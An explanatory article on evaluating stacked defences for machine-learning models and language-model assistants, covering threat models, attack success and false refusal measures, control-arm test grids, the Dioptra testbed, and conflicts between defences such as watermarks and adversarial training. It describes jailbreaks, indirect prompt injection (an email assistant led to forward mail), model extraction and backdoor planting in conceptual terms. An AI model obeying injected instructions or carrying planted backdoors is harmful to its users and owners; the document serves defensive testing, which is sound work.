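# Testing combined defences to judge whether a deployed AI model is adequately protected

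## What a combined-defence test examines

A combined-defence test evaluates a machine-learning model with all of its protections running at once, to establish whether together they are good enough for the owner's intended use. The model may be a classifier, which sorts inputs such as X-rays or card payments into categories, or a large language model, which generates text and can often operate other software. A defence is any measure meant to make attacks less successful. Each defence in a set deployed together is a layer, and the full set, in the order the layers run, is a stack.

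Researchers have mostly tested defences one at a time. In *Landseer*, a framework for running defences in combination, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) point out that each published defence typically addresses one risk in isolation, while a deployed system has to meet several requirements at once. Published figures for individual defences therefore don't show how the combination will perform.

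### The attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive models, which output a label or number, from generative models, which produce content such as text or images. Predictive models face four main kinds of attack.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the trained model gives the wrong output. Researchers have done this to a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being trained. Google kept updating Gmail's spam classifier on newly received mail, and around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt it so that later malicious messages would get through.

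Privacy attacks extract information about the training data. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If that set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, finding someone's record in it reveals that they have the disease. In model theft, or model extraction, the attacker sends the model queries and uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well. Early demonstrations worked on online prediction services running models as simple as decision trees. Attackers now apply the same idea to language models on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew over 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to improve their own systems.

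Language models have further weaknesses because they take instructions in ordinary language. A jailbreak is a prompt with which the user gets round the restrictions on what the model will produce. Some jailbreaks exploit the fact that safety training covers less ground than general training, so that a model which refuses a request in English may answer it in a less common language. Prompt injection, in its indirect form, comes from a third party. The model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, and an outsider can plant instructions in a document or message that the model will process. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an assistant built into an email program, which a planted instruction could cause to forward the user's mail to an attacker. The user has done nothing wrong and is the victim. (In direct injection, the user writes the overriding instruction.)

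### Where defences act

Sharma and colleagues sort defences by the stage of a model's life at which they intervene. Before training, a defence changes the data, for instance by removing records that look poisoned. During training, it changes the learning procedure. Adversarial training, a common protection against evasion, generates altered inputs while the model is learning and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. Differentially private training adds controlled noise, which limits how much anyone can learn from the model about a single record. After training, a defence can modify the finished model, for example by pruning some of its weights or by fine-tuning it with a further, shorter round of training. In deployment, a defence works on the inputs and outputs and leaves the model unchanged.

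The labels vary between authors. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) uses three stages and counts the treatment of inputs and outputs as post-training.

Most of the defences that a company adds around a language model sit at the input and output. One filter checks the prompt and another checks the answer. If the model can operate other software, gates also check each action it proposes before the action runs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which these gates consist of fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, one or more language models acting as judges, and sometimes a human reviewer.

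The model's safety training is also a layer of defence, though often one that the company deploying the model doesn't control. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, note that a company which reaches a model through a provider's interface leaves this layer to the provider, whereas a company which runs an open model is responsible for it. A tester may therefore be able to measure what the safety training contributes without being able to change it, or even to learn when the provider has changed it.

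### Two meanings of "combining defences"

The phrase "combining defences" covers two situations that have little in common beyond the name.

In a combined defence, several layers guard against the same threat. The hope is that one layer catches what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards around a language model, all meant to stop jailbreaks. The safeguards included a filter for improbable text, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and small classifiers that take the main model's internal activations as input. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

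In the other situation, a single model needs protection from several different threats. A hospital that trains a classifier on patient records might want adversarial training against evasion, differential privacy against membership inference, and a watermark, which is a planted pattern of behaviour that would let the hospital recognise a stolen copy. Each defence is meant to counter only its own threat, but they may conflict, meaning that adding one makes another markedly less effective. Conflicts can arise because all three defences shape the same learned parameters. For example, adversarial training can suppress the planted pattern that a watermark depends on.

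These situations need different measurements. When several layers defend against one threat, the tester can count the attacks that get past all of them. Defences against different threats have no shared outcome, so the tester has to compare each defence's own score with and without the others in place, and track accuracy on ordinary inputs throughout. Sharma and colleagues, for example, score a defence against evasion by the model's accuracy on altered inputs and a watermark by how reliably its owner can detect it. Many systems would need both kinds of test. An insurer's assistant might have three filters against prompt injection and also run on a model fine-tuned with privacy protection for the claims records.

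### The multiplication argument

The case for stacking layers against one threat usually rests on multiplying their miss rates. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks, another misses 20%, and their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer and 20 of those also get past the second, so the combined miss rate is 2%. This rate falls very quickly as more layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* includes an example in which assuming independence brings the probability of a safety failure down to one in ten billion.

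The 2% figure assumes that the layers fail independently, which nothing guarantees. If every attack that beats the better layer also beats the weaker one, all 100 get through, and the pair performs exactly as well as the better layer alone. The pair cannot do worse on the same inputs, because any attack that both layers miss is one that the better layer misses. If the two layers never miss the same attack, nothing gets through. Separate tests of the layers therefore establish only that the share of attacks that get past both is between 0% and 10%, and they give no particular reason to choose 2%.

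Alotaibi and Ahmed set out the exact relation. For two layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs,

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With miss rates of 10% and 20% the square root comes to 0.12. A correlation of zero gives back the 2%, and a correlation of 0.25 gives 5%. Complete overlap, at 10%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67 and not 1, because two layers with different miss rates cannot agree on every case.

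Layers often miss the same cases, as Yang found for pairs of language-model judges. A second layer can still help when this happens. In this example, with a correlation of 0.25, adding the weaker layer halves the number of attacks that get past the better one. However, a forecast that assumed the layers' misses were independent would put the number of attacks that get past both too low by a factor of two and a half.

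The arithmetic also assumes that each layer can detect the attack at all. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an insurer's assistant, using assumed detection rates. When the user writes the malicious instruction, the model refuses 60% of the time, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 6% of attempts succeed (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). When the instruction arrives inside a retrieved document, the input classifier barely helps, because it checks only the user's prompt. Adding it reduces the success rate only from 80% to 76%, and adding the output filter reduces it to 42%. The rate drops to 4.2% once a separate model, with no permissions of its own, handles the untrusted documents. An attempt to retrieve documents that the user has no right to see passes every classifier in the example, and only an access check on the documents themselves stops it. The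 number of layers that can act on a given attack is therefore a better guide to protection than the total number of layers.

### The basic measures

The figures below are invented. A tester sends 1,000 attack inputs and 1,000 harmless requests to a chatbot with two filters, A and B, that both check the prompt. The tester runs both filters on every input, including those A has already blocked, to record what B does with each one.

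| | Filter A | Filter B | A and B together | Whole system, including the model's own refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack inputs blocked | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) | 950 (95%) | – |
| Attack inputs let through | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) | – |
| Attacks that obtain a harmful answer | – | – | – | 30 (3%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 (2%) | 30 (3%) | 45 (4.5%) | 55 (5.5%) |

The top row gives the block rate, the share of attack inputs that a layer stops, regardless of how the model would have answered. A miss occurs when a layer lets through a harmful input or, if the model can act, a harmful action. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every layer in the set lets through, here 5%. A composition estimate predicts this rate from tests of each layer on its own. Here, multiplying the separate miss rates gives an estimate of 2%.

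A miss becomes a successful attack only if the model then gives a harmful answer. Fifty inputs passed both filters, but the model refused 20 of them, which leaves 30 harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked test items, on which the attacker gets the harmful result. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the monitor fails to flag it and an automated grader judges the model's answer harmful. It requires both because rewording a request to get past a monitor can remove the harmful content, and counting that miss as a success would be wrong when the attacker got nothing useful.

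Under the definition, successes can be counted per attempt or per test item, and the choice can change the rate a great deal. Suppose the 1,000 attack inputs were ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. The 30 successes might all fall on three of those requests, or each might fall on a different one. The success rate per attempt is 3% either way, but the rate per request could be anything from 3% to 30%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that it means little until the tester has specified what counts as success, which harmful goals are in scope and under what conditions the attacker works. They liken comparing mismatched rates to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The grader's accuracy is a separate issue from the choice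 of counting rule, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) treats it separately.

A false refusal is a harmless request that the protected system fails to answer. An attack has to get past every layer, but any single layer can block a harmless request, so an extra filter can add false refusals but never remove them. In the table, A and B wrongly block 45 requests between them (they overlap on five), and the model declines another ten. The block rate alone doesn't show whether a system is usable, since a system that refused every request would also block every attack.

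### Adequate against whom, for what use, at what cost

A reader cannot tell from the table whether a 3% attack success rate is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any acceptable level of risk, saying that it depends too heavily on the application.

What a combined-defence test examines depends first on its threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Real attackers differ widely on all of these. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. Combined defences could handle such attackers well and still fail against one who knows every layer and has the resources to search for an input that passes them all.

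How the model is used matters as much. A chatbot that explains opening hours and an agent that can delete a company's database might have the same miss rate, but a single miss by the agent could do far more damage. Protection also has drawbacks, including false refusals, added computing time and sometimes lower accuracy. Adversarial training, for example, takes a lot of computation and usually makes a model somewhat worse on ordinary inputs. An owner might reasonably accept these drawbacks for the agent but not for the chatbot.

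No one can test every combination of attacks, defences, model designs and datasets. NIST, which built the Dioptra software platform for experiments of this kind, describes a "combinatorial explosion" of them. Before choosing which to test, a tester has to be able to say whom the combined defences should be adequate against, for what use, and with what trade-offs.

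## Setting the question, the pass mark and the test grid

Before running any attack, a tester decides what the defences protect and from whom, which outcomes count as harm, how many of them the owner will accept, and which versions of the system to compare. A tester who makes these decisions after seeing the results can easily pick definitions that make the defences look good. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also begins its five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards by asking developers to state the requirements the safeguards must satisfy.

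Alotaibi and Ahmed work through choosing defences for a customer-support assistant, a useful running example. A company runs its own language model of about 8 billion parameters behind a public chat page, and the model answers from help articles it retrieves.

### Assets, goals and access

A threat model starts with assets, the things an attacker could take, damage or misuse. For the support assistant, these might be customers' order records, the accuracy of the help articles and the service's availability. The tester can use the assets to identify attackers' goals. Alotaibi and Ahmed list obtaining prohibited content, hijacking the model's behaviour, extracting training data or parameters, poisoning the model, and denial of service. Few systems face all of these equally, so the tester should name the ones in scope.

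Access means what the attacker can reach. Alotaibi and Ahmed grade it in five tiers.

| Tier | What the attacker can reach | Typical attack | What exposes a system to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Only the surroundings of the model, such as retrieved documents or software components | Indirect prompt injection | Retrieval and tool use |
| A1 | The model's inputs and outputs | Jailbreaks | A public interface |
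| A2 | Also the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Jailbreaks guided by those probabilities | An interface that returns them |
| A3 | Also the model's weights | Fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour | Released weights |
| A4 | The training or fine-tuning data | Poisoning | Training data from third parties |

Tiers A1 to A3 build on one another, but A0 and A4 are separate, so the numbers are not a ranking of difficulty. For example, an A0 attacker who plants text in a help article may never query the model. The support assistant faces A1 through its chat page and A0 through retrieval. If the company keeps its weights private and trains only on its own data, A3 and A4 fall outside the main threat.

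Adding layers doesn't necessarily cover more tiers. A stack of three classifiers, a filter for improbable text and a defence that tests slightly altered copies of each prompt still covers only A1. If the system is exposed to a tier that no technical layer covers, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend recording an organisational or contractual control for it, so that nobody assumes the stack covers it.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) distinguish four levels of knowledge in *CARE*, a study of machine-learning detectors for malware, spam and network intrusions. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the detector and has to build a substitute to practise on. A grey-box attacker knows part of the design and can query the detector. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, and a transparent-box attacker also knows which defences surround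 it. A customer who can reach a language model only through its chat page might still learn from a company blog post which filters are running. If the threat model includes attackers who know which defences are in place, the test needs adaptive attacks, which are designed against those specific defences.

The last item is the attacker's budget: how many queries they can make, how much computing power they can buy, and whether they can fine-tune a model. The tester should record specific figures, such as 500 attempts per harmful request. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites earlier work in which success rates changed with the attack budget, the model's configuration and the prompt template. A 3% success rate therefore applies to an attacker with roughly the budget the tester assumed.

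### The harm that counts as a success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* treats harmfulness as something nobody can observe directly, and attack success as one way to measure it. People may judge the same content differently across languages and cultures.

A written criterion with borderline examples helps graders judge consistently. For the support assistant, "the answer contains another customer's order details" is easy to grade consistently, but two graders applying "the answer gives harmful advice" could produce different success rates from the same transcripts. Whatever the criterion, the tester has to use the same grader on every version of the system, or some of the difference between versions may come from the grading.

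For a system that can act, it is not enough to measure whether the attacker achieves their exact goal. *DefenseComposer* (2026), which tests combined defences against indirect prompt injection, also tracks attacked runs in which the agent makes calls that change something. In three of its comparisons, these runs became more common while the attack success rate stayed the same. The agent had changed something, but not in the way the attacker intended. If an assistant cancels a customer's order by mistake, the customer is affected whether or not the attacker wanted that result, so an owner may want a separate limit on unwanted actions.

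With security classifiers, testers can make the opposite mistake. An altered malware file that the detector accepts is a successful attack only if it still runs and does harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict which features an attack may change, so that the altered features still correspond to a real file or real network traffic.

### The pass mark

A pass mark needs both a maximum attack success rate and a maximum false refusal rate, because a stack of defences can easily meet one limit if it is allowed to exceed the other.

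The owner can start from the damage they could absorb. If the company expects 2,000 attempts a month to obtain order records and could deal with ten leaks, the success rate per attempt has to stay at or below 0.5%. These figures are invented. The method is crude because attackers repeat whatever works, but it requires the owner to say how much harm is tolerable. The owner of an agent that can delete a database may decide that no harm is tolerable.

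The limit should apply to the most successful attack in scope, because an average can hide it. Zhang and colleagues trained a network-intrusion detector on altered inputs from several attacks at once, giving each attack equal weight. The detector then resisted five attacks about 98% of the time and a sixth only 4.91% of the time. The average is about 83%, but any attacker who could choose would use the sixth attack.

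For false refusals, Alotaibi and Ahmed advise setting a refusal budget before choosing any layers. The budget is the share of harmless traffic that the owner can afford to lose, and every layer draws on it. If the layers wrongly refuse shares f₁, f₂, …, fₙ of harmless requests, and do so independently,

share refused by the stack = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

Five layers that each refuse 0.5% of harmless requests would together refuse at most 2.5%, the sum of their separate rates, and less if they refuse some of the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a pair of input and output classifiers that raised refusals in production by 0.38 percentage points. They conclude that false refusals usually limit the number of layers before computing cost does. An owner should set the limit on the whole system's refusals, including those by the model itself, because a customer can't tell which component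 refused.

Computing overhead still needs a limit. Alotaibi and Ahmed sort defences into five classes by the kind of overhead they add. The figures below are for the support assistant.

| Class | What the defence adds | Example | Extra computation per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text in the prompt | A 200-token safety instruction | 6.8% |
| B | Further model runs | Two checks by a classifier as large as the main model | 182% |
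| | | Two checks by a 1-billion-parameter classifier | 22.7% |
| C | Several altered copies of each query | Four copies, for only the 5% of traffic flagged as suspicious | 15% on average |
| D | Training before deployment | Fine-tuning against prompt injection | Close to zero |
| E | A reading of the model's internal activations | A small classifier on every layer of the network | About 0.002% |

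Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated these percentages by counting arithmetic operations, so they are estimates of computation, not waiting time. A class B check may delay the answer by more than its percentage suggests if the user has to wait for it to finish. The classes a defender can use also depend on its access to the model. Class D requires the ability to train the model and class E requires access to its activations, so a company that rents a model through a provider's interface can add only classes A, B and C, whatever its budget.

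### Choosing the data

The test data must include harmless traffic as well as targets for attack. Ordinary requests from the system's own users are the best source, because a false refusal rate measured on another system's traffic may not apply to this one. A tester can add harmless requests that look dangerous, which filters are most likely to block by mistake. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to OR-Bench, a collection of about 80,000 prompts that appear toxic but are safe to answer.

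Some of the test data should also differ from the data the developers used to tune the defences. If they set a filter's threshold on one collection of prompts, a good score on more prompts from that collection may show only that the threshold suits that collection. The unfamiliar data could come from another language, a later period or a different group of users. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the standard benchmarks are mostly in English, which would leave a gap in testing a support assistant with customers in several countries.

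Results can differ greatly between datasets. The equal-weight training that Zhang and colleagues used let a detector resist one common attack 98.45% of the time on network traffic, but only 14.71% of the time on Bodmas, a malware dataset. They split each dataset into training, validation and test parts in the ratio 3:1:1, so the test data came from the same source as the training data. Bodmas covers about a year of malware, so splitting it by date would also have tested the detectors on samples newer than their training data.

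For the support assistant, three datasets might be a held-out sample from the source used for tuning, a sample of recent customer traffic, and requests in a language the developers didn't use for tuning. Each would contain harmless requests and harmful ones for the attacks to work on.

### The control arms

A control arm is one version of the system in the comparison. A combined-defence test needs four kinds: no defence, each layer alone, the full stack, and the full stack with one layer removed. Alotaibi and Ahmed's test procedure starts with the undefended model, then tests each defence by itself, first on prepared attacks and then on adaptive ones, and finally tests the stack. Removing one layer at a time shows what each layer contributes when the others are present, which those steps don't measure.

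The invented figures below show how often one attack succeeds against a support assistant with five layers of defence. The attack succeeds 60% of the time with no defences and 4% of the time with all five.

| Layer | This layer alone | Full stack without this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 50% | 2% |
| Input classifier | 20% | 5% |
| Activation classifier | 22% | 5% |
| Output classifier | 30% | 12% |
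| Gate on actions | 60% | 4% |

The no-defence rate shows whether the attack is strong enough to test the defences. If it succeeded only 5% of the time against the bare model, we would learn little about the stack from its 4% rate. If a provider has built safety training into the model, "no defence" can only mean no added defence. Comparing each layer alone with the bare model shows how much that layer lowers the success rate. Here the gate on actions does nothing, which makes sense if the attacker only wants text, but it might be the most useful layer against an attack aimed at the refund tool.

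The right-hand column shows what each layer adds to the others. Removing the output classifier triples the attack success rate, so that layer catches attacks that the rest miss. The input classifier is stronger than the output classifier when each is used alone, but removing it barely changes the success rate because other layers catch most of the same attacks. Removing the safety instruction halves the success rate. Unless that is due to chance, the instruction conflicts with another layer, perhaps by altering the text that the other layer checks.

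These comparisons work only if nothing else changes between arms. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents that keep a memory, changes only the defence and uses the same model, memory system, prompt, questions and grader throughout. Each run also writes to its own storage, so nothing one run saves or blocks can affect another.

When the study's four defences were wrapped around one another, a component that reorders retrieved memories lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. The crash made the fault obvious, and it was fixed before the reported runs, but *The Price of Safety* points out that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. *DefenseComposer* describes a related case, in which an agent completed a transaction under each defence separately but produced malformed output under the full stack. A tester who recorded only attack success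 might mistake such breakage for protection, which is another reason to run harmless tasks in every arm.

Testing fewer combinations of defences makes it harder to tell which defence worked. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) counts 40 security findings with no defences, 25 with refusals only, 6 with usage limits only and 0 with a full stack. Six of the 40 concerned agents that could do too much. Neither refusals nor usage limits alone removed any of the six, but the full stack removed them all. These four tests can't show which part of the full stack was responsible, but repeating the test with one part removed at a time would.

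### Counting the runs

Five defence layers, each on or off, give 2⁵ = 32 settings. With four attacks, three datasets and three repeats, testing every setting takes 32 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,152 runs. The control arms need only 12 settings: one with no defence, five with a single layer, one with the full stack and five with one layer removed. That comes to 12 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 runs. If each run takes ten minutes and they run one at a time, the full grid would take eight days and the smaller one three.

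Testing harmless traffic adds one run without an attack for each setting, dataset and repeat, which brings the totals to 1,440 runs for all settings and 540 for the control arms alone. Three repeats give only a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. The saving from testing only the control arms grows quickly with the number of layers, since n layers have 2ⁿ settings but only 2n + 2 control arms. Ten layers would have 1,024 settings and 22 control arms.

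Training-time defences require the tester to train a separate model for each setting. If all five defences acted during training, the control arms would need 108 trained models (12 settings, three datasets, three repeats) and the full grid would need 288. Testing filters can take much less computation. If the filters only block text or let it through, and the attack inputs are fixed, the tester can log every filter's decision on every input and work out the result of any combination from the log. This method doesn't work if the attacker adapts to each setting, or if a layer rewrites the text, because the next layer then receives different input.

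The smaller grid omits 20 settings, the ten with exactly two layers on and the ten with exactly three. A tester who skips them can miss several kinds of interaction.

The most dangerous case is probably a pair of layers where either can make up for the loss of the other. In the invented table, removing either the input classifier or the activation classifier raises the attack success rate by one percentage point. An owner might conclude that neither matters much and drop both to save money. Without both, the rate might be 6% or 25%, and none of the 12 arms can show which.

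A third layer can also hide a conflict between two others by catching whatever they let through. The full stack's result then looks fine until someone replaces the third layer. Even when a conflict shows up, comparing the arms may not reveal both layers. In the table, the safety instruction appears to harm another layer, but the results don't show which one.

Running the instruction with each of the other four layers would narrow this down. Each extra setting adds 36 attacked runs, so these four pairs add 144. One more setting, with both classifiers removed, would show whether each compensates when the other is missing, and would bring the total to 612 runs. This is still little more than half the full grid, and a tester who already suspects particular pairs can choose the extra settings to test them.

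Neither grid tests different orders of the layers. Five layers can run in 120 different orders, and a layer that changes the prompt affects everything after it. *DefenseComposer* concludes that testers should evaluate the complete order in use. Both grids should therefore keep the layers in the order the owner plans to deploy, and any change of order requires new runs.

### Running the grid with Dioptra

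Running hundreds of jobs by hand invites mistakes, and another team should be able to repeat the test. NIST's Dioptra is free software for running such tests. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described a modular testbed in which researchers could swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. Version 1.0.0, released in July 2024, has a web interface and records each experiment's history. In late May 2026, the newest version listed on PyPI, the public index of Python software, was 1.1.0, released on 19 February 2026 (PyPI, 2026).

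NIST's *Dioptra Components* describes a workflow built from tasks, which are Python functions that might load a dataset, apply an attack or calculate a score. The tester lists the tasks in a text file, which also specifies how the output of one feeds into another. NIST calls the resulting workflow an entrypoint. For the support assistant, its parameters could be five on/off switches, the attack, the dataset and a random seed.

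A job is one run of the workflow with those values filled in, so the smaller grid would be 432 jobs from a single workflow. A queue passes each job to a worker, which supplies the software and the processor or graphics card the job needs. Dioptra records numerical results as metrics and can save other outputs, such as a trained model, for later jobs to use. It also takes snapshots of the workflow and its components, so a tester can go back to the exact versions that produced a result. According to NIST's *Dioptra*, testers can manage all this through a web page, a Python program, or any other software that can send requests to Dioptra's programming interface.

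Version 1.1.0 has user logins, but all users belong to one public group, and NIST describes finer access controls as "coming soon". So a company would need another way to keep sensitive attack data from some of its own testers. The snapshots also can't preserve a language model that runs on a provider's servers, so repeating a job after the provider updates the model may give a different result.

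Evaluators using Dioptra, NIST's testbed, have to choose the threat model and the pass mark themselves. Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022) reported NIST's advice to identify threat and deployment assumptions, relevant attacks and suitable metrics as part of the assessment.

### Earlier testbeds: GARD and CARE

DARPA (2021), the US defence department's research agency, released an earlier set of tools from its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. The main one, Armory, is a testbed for running defences repeatedly against known attacks in adjustable scenarios. It draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library. The release also included APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against printed patches placed in real scenes to fool them.

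Google Research contributed a collection of defences that its researchers knew to be broken, so that evaluators could practise on them. Testers could also use these defences to check a test grid. If a tester's attacks fail against a defence that experts have already broken, the attacks are too weak to support any conclusion about a new stack.

CARE, the 2024 platform by Zhang and colleagues, covers five datasets, 12 detectors, 15 attacks and eight defences. The datasets contain network traffic, encrypted Android traffic, spam links from Twitter and two collections of malware. Three of the defences are ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, and five are forms of adversarial training. Pairing every dataset with every detector, attack and defence would give 7,200 combinations, many of them impossible. For instance, six of the attacks use a model's gradient, which measures how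 small changes to the input affect the output, and decision trees have no gradient. When comparing attacks, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the network-traffic dataset fully but examined only two ensembles on three other datasets.

In these tests, ensembles gave no dependable protection. On network traffic, an ensemble of tree models resisted one attack better than a single decision tree did, but worse than a random forest, a standard model that already combines many trees. The attack succeeded 50.85% of the time against the ensemble, 99.74% against the single tree and 13.69% against the random forest. Two other attacks, which need only the detector's final decisions, beat the tree ensemble 99.74% of the time.

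Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who adjusts a mixture of known attacks to suit the target. On network traffic, equal-weight adversarial training resisted this attacker 4.91% of the time, and training on the strongest attack for each input resisted 3.88%. Their method, which searches for the weighting that best withstands all the attacks at once, reached 98.19%.

For every defence and dataset in this comparison, the adaptive attacker did exactly as well as the strongest of the six individual attacks. The 98.19% figure therefore shows resistance to these six known attacks, which appear to be the same ones that supplied the training examples. It is weak evidence that the detector would resist a new attack. The results for Android traffic also differ from those for Twitter spam by a whole number of percentage points in every case, although many are given to two decimal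 places. Separate measurements would hardly ever produce this pattern, so the network-traffic and malware results are a safer basis for the study's conclusions.

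## Predicting whether two defences will undermine each other

A tester who can test only a few extra settings has to guess which pairs of defences are likely to undermine each other. Researchers have tried to make that guess systematic by looking at how each defence works and what it changes.

### Two causes of conflict

Ownership watermarks show the problem because many of them are built from backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden association, learned from doctored training data, that makes a model give a certain output when a certain pattern appears in the input. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Attackers plant backdoors, but owners can too. Suppose a company adds a white square to some of its training images and labels them all "sandal". If a competitor's model also calls everything with a white square a sandal, it is probably a copy.

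This kind of watermark depends on a weakness in the model, so a defence that removes the weakness also removes the watermark. Duddu and colleagues identify this as one of two causes of conflict between defences, and they measured an example on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. Their watermarked classifier gave the owner's chosen label to 99.9% of images with the white square. After they fine-tuned it on clean data, a common defence against poisoning, the figure fell to 10.2%, about the same as for a classifier with no watermark.

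The other cause is overwriting. If two defences adjust the model's parameters one after the other, the second round of training can undo what the first achieved, even if neither defence relies on any weakness. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other causes.

### Six pairs on three datasets

Much of the evidence comes from Szyller and Asokan's *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023). They combined each of three ways of proving ownership with adversarial training and with differentially private training.

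The first ownership method was a backdoor watermark made of 100 images from an unrelated dataset, such as traffic signs for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Another, radioactive data, makes tiny changes to a tenth of the training images so the owner can later detect whether a model was trained on them. Dataset inference tests statistically whether a suspect model responds to the owner's training examples as a copy would, and it requires no changes to the training data.

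Szyller and Asokan trained each pair ten times on each of three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They counted a pair as conflicting if it lost more than 10 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, 10 points of accuracy on altered inputs or 30 points of watermark accuracy, compared with each defence alone. They also counted a pair as conflicting if the owner could no longer prove ownership with confidence, which for radioactive data meant a detection score below 0.01.

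| Pair | Measure affected | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark, private training | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% | Yes |
| Backdoor watermark, adversarial training | Accuracy on altered inputs | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% | Yes, on two datasets |
| Radioactive data, private training | Detection score | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 | No |
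| Radioactive data, adversarial training | Detection score | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 | Yes |
| Dataset inference, private training | None | – | – | – | No |
| Dataset inference, adversarial training | None | – | – | – | No |

Private training destroyed the backdoor watermark, as Szyller and Asokan had expected. Private training limits how much a model can learn from any single record, but a backdoor watermark consists of a few odd records that the model has to memorise.

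When adversarial training was combined with a backdoor watermark, watermark accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%, but the protection against evasion suffered. The researchers had expected the watermark to weaken instead. They tentatively suggest that the watermark images, which carry random labels, make it easier for an attacker to find a small change that causes the model to make a mistake. Adversarial training did wipe out radioactive data, whose marks resemble the altered inputs that it teaches a model to resist.

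Szyller and Asokan tried to repair the conflicts. Weakening one defence to help the other either achieved little or gave up too much protection. They also tried exempting the watermark images from the second defence. With private training, this restored watermark accuracy to 97% on MNIST and 99% on FashionMNIST, but only 67% on CIFAR-10, and it was unclear whether the model still counted as private. With adversarial training, accuracy on altered FashionMNIST images stayed at 51%.

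Dataset inference had no conflicts, but it sometimes identified a model as stolen when someone had trained it independently on similar data. An owner who chose it for its compatibility could accuse an innocent company.

### Side effects on other risks

A defence can also make a model more vulnerable to an attack that the defence wasn't designed to stop, even when no other defence is present. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) call this an unintended interaction in their survey *SoK*. Adversarial training, for example, can make membership inference easier. A hospital that used it to protect a classifier of patient records might therefore help an attacker find out whose records were in the training data, even if the hospital had no privacy defence for adversarial training to weaken.

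The survey traces these effects to overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record:

memorisation of a record = P(correct label, if the record was in the training data) − P(correct label, if it was not).

If a model would label a patient's record correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 40% of the time otherwise, the record's memorisation score is the difference, 0.55. A high score makes it easier for an attacker to tell that the record was in the training set. Defences can raise or lower the score, for instance by changing how close the training records lie to the boundary between two classes.

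*Amulet* (2025), a Python library for measuring interactions between defences and risks, treats conflicts between defences as a separate problem. But the two are connected, because a defence that reduces a weakness as a side effect conflicts with any other defence that relies on that weakness.

Duddu and colleagues considered rejecting any pair of defences in which one raises the risk that the other addresses. They found that this rule would discard pairs that work well together, including adversarial training with dataset inference.

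### The Def\Con procedure

Duddu and colleagues' method, Def\Con, predicts conflicts from a few properties of each defence, without training a model. The tester puts the two defences in the order they will run, then works through the four questions below, answering two or three of them.

1. Do both defences act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If they do, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
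2. Does the later defence make global changes? A global change alters the model itself or transforms every training record, whereas a local change affects only some records or predictions. If the later defence makes global changes, predict a conflict, because it will overwrite the earlier one. Otherwise, predict that the pair is compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness, such as the model's ability to learn backdoors? If not, predict that the pair is compatible. If it does, go to question 4.
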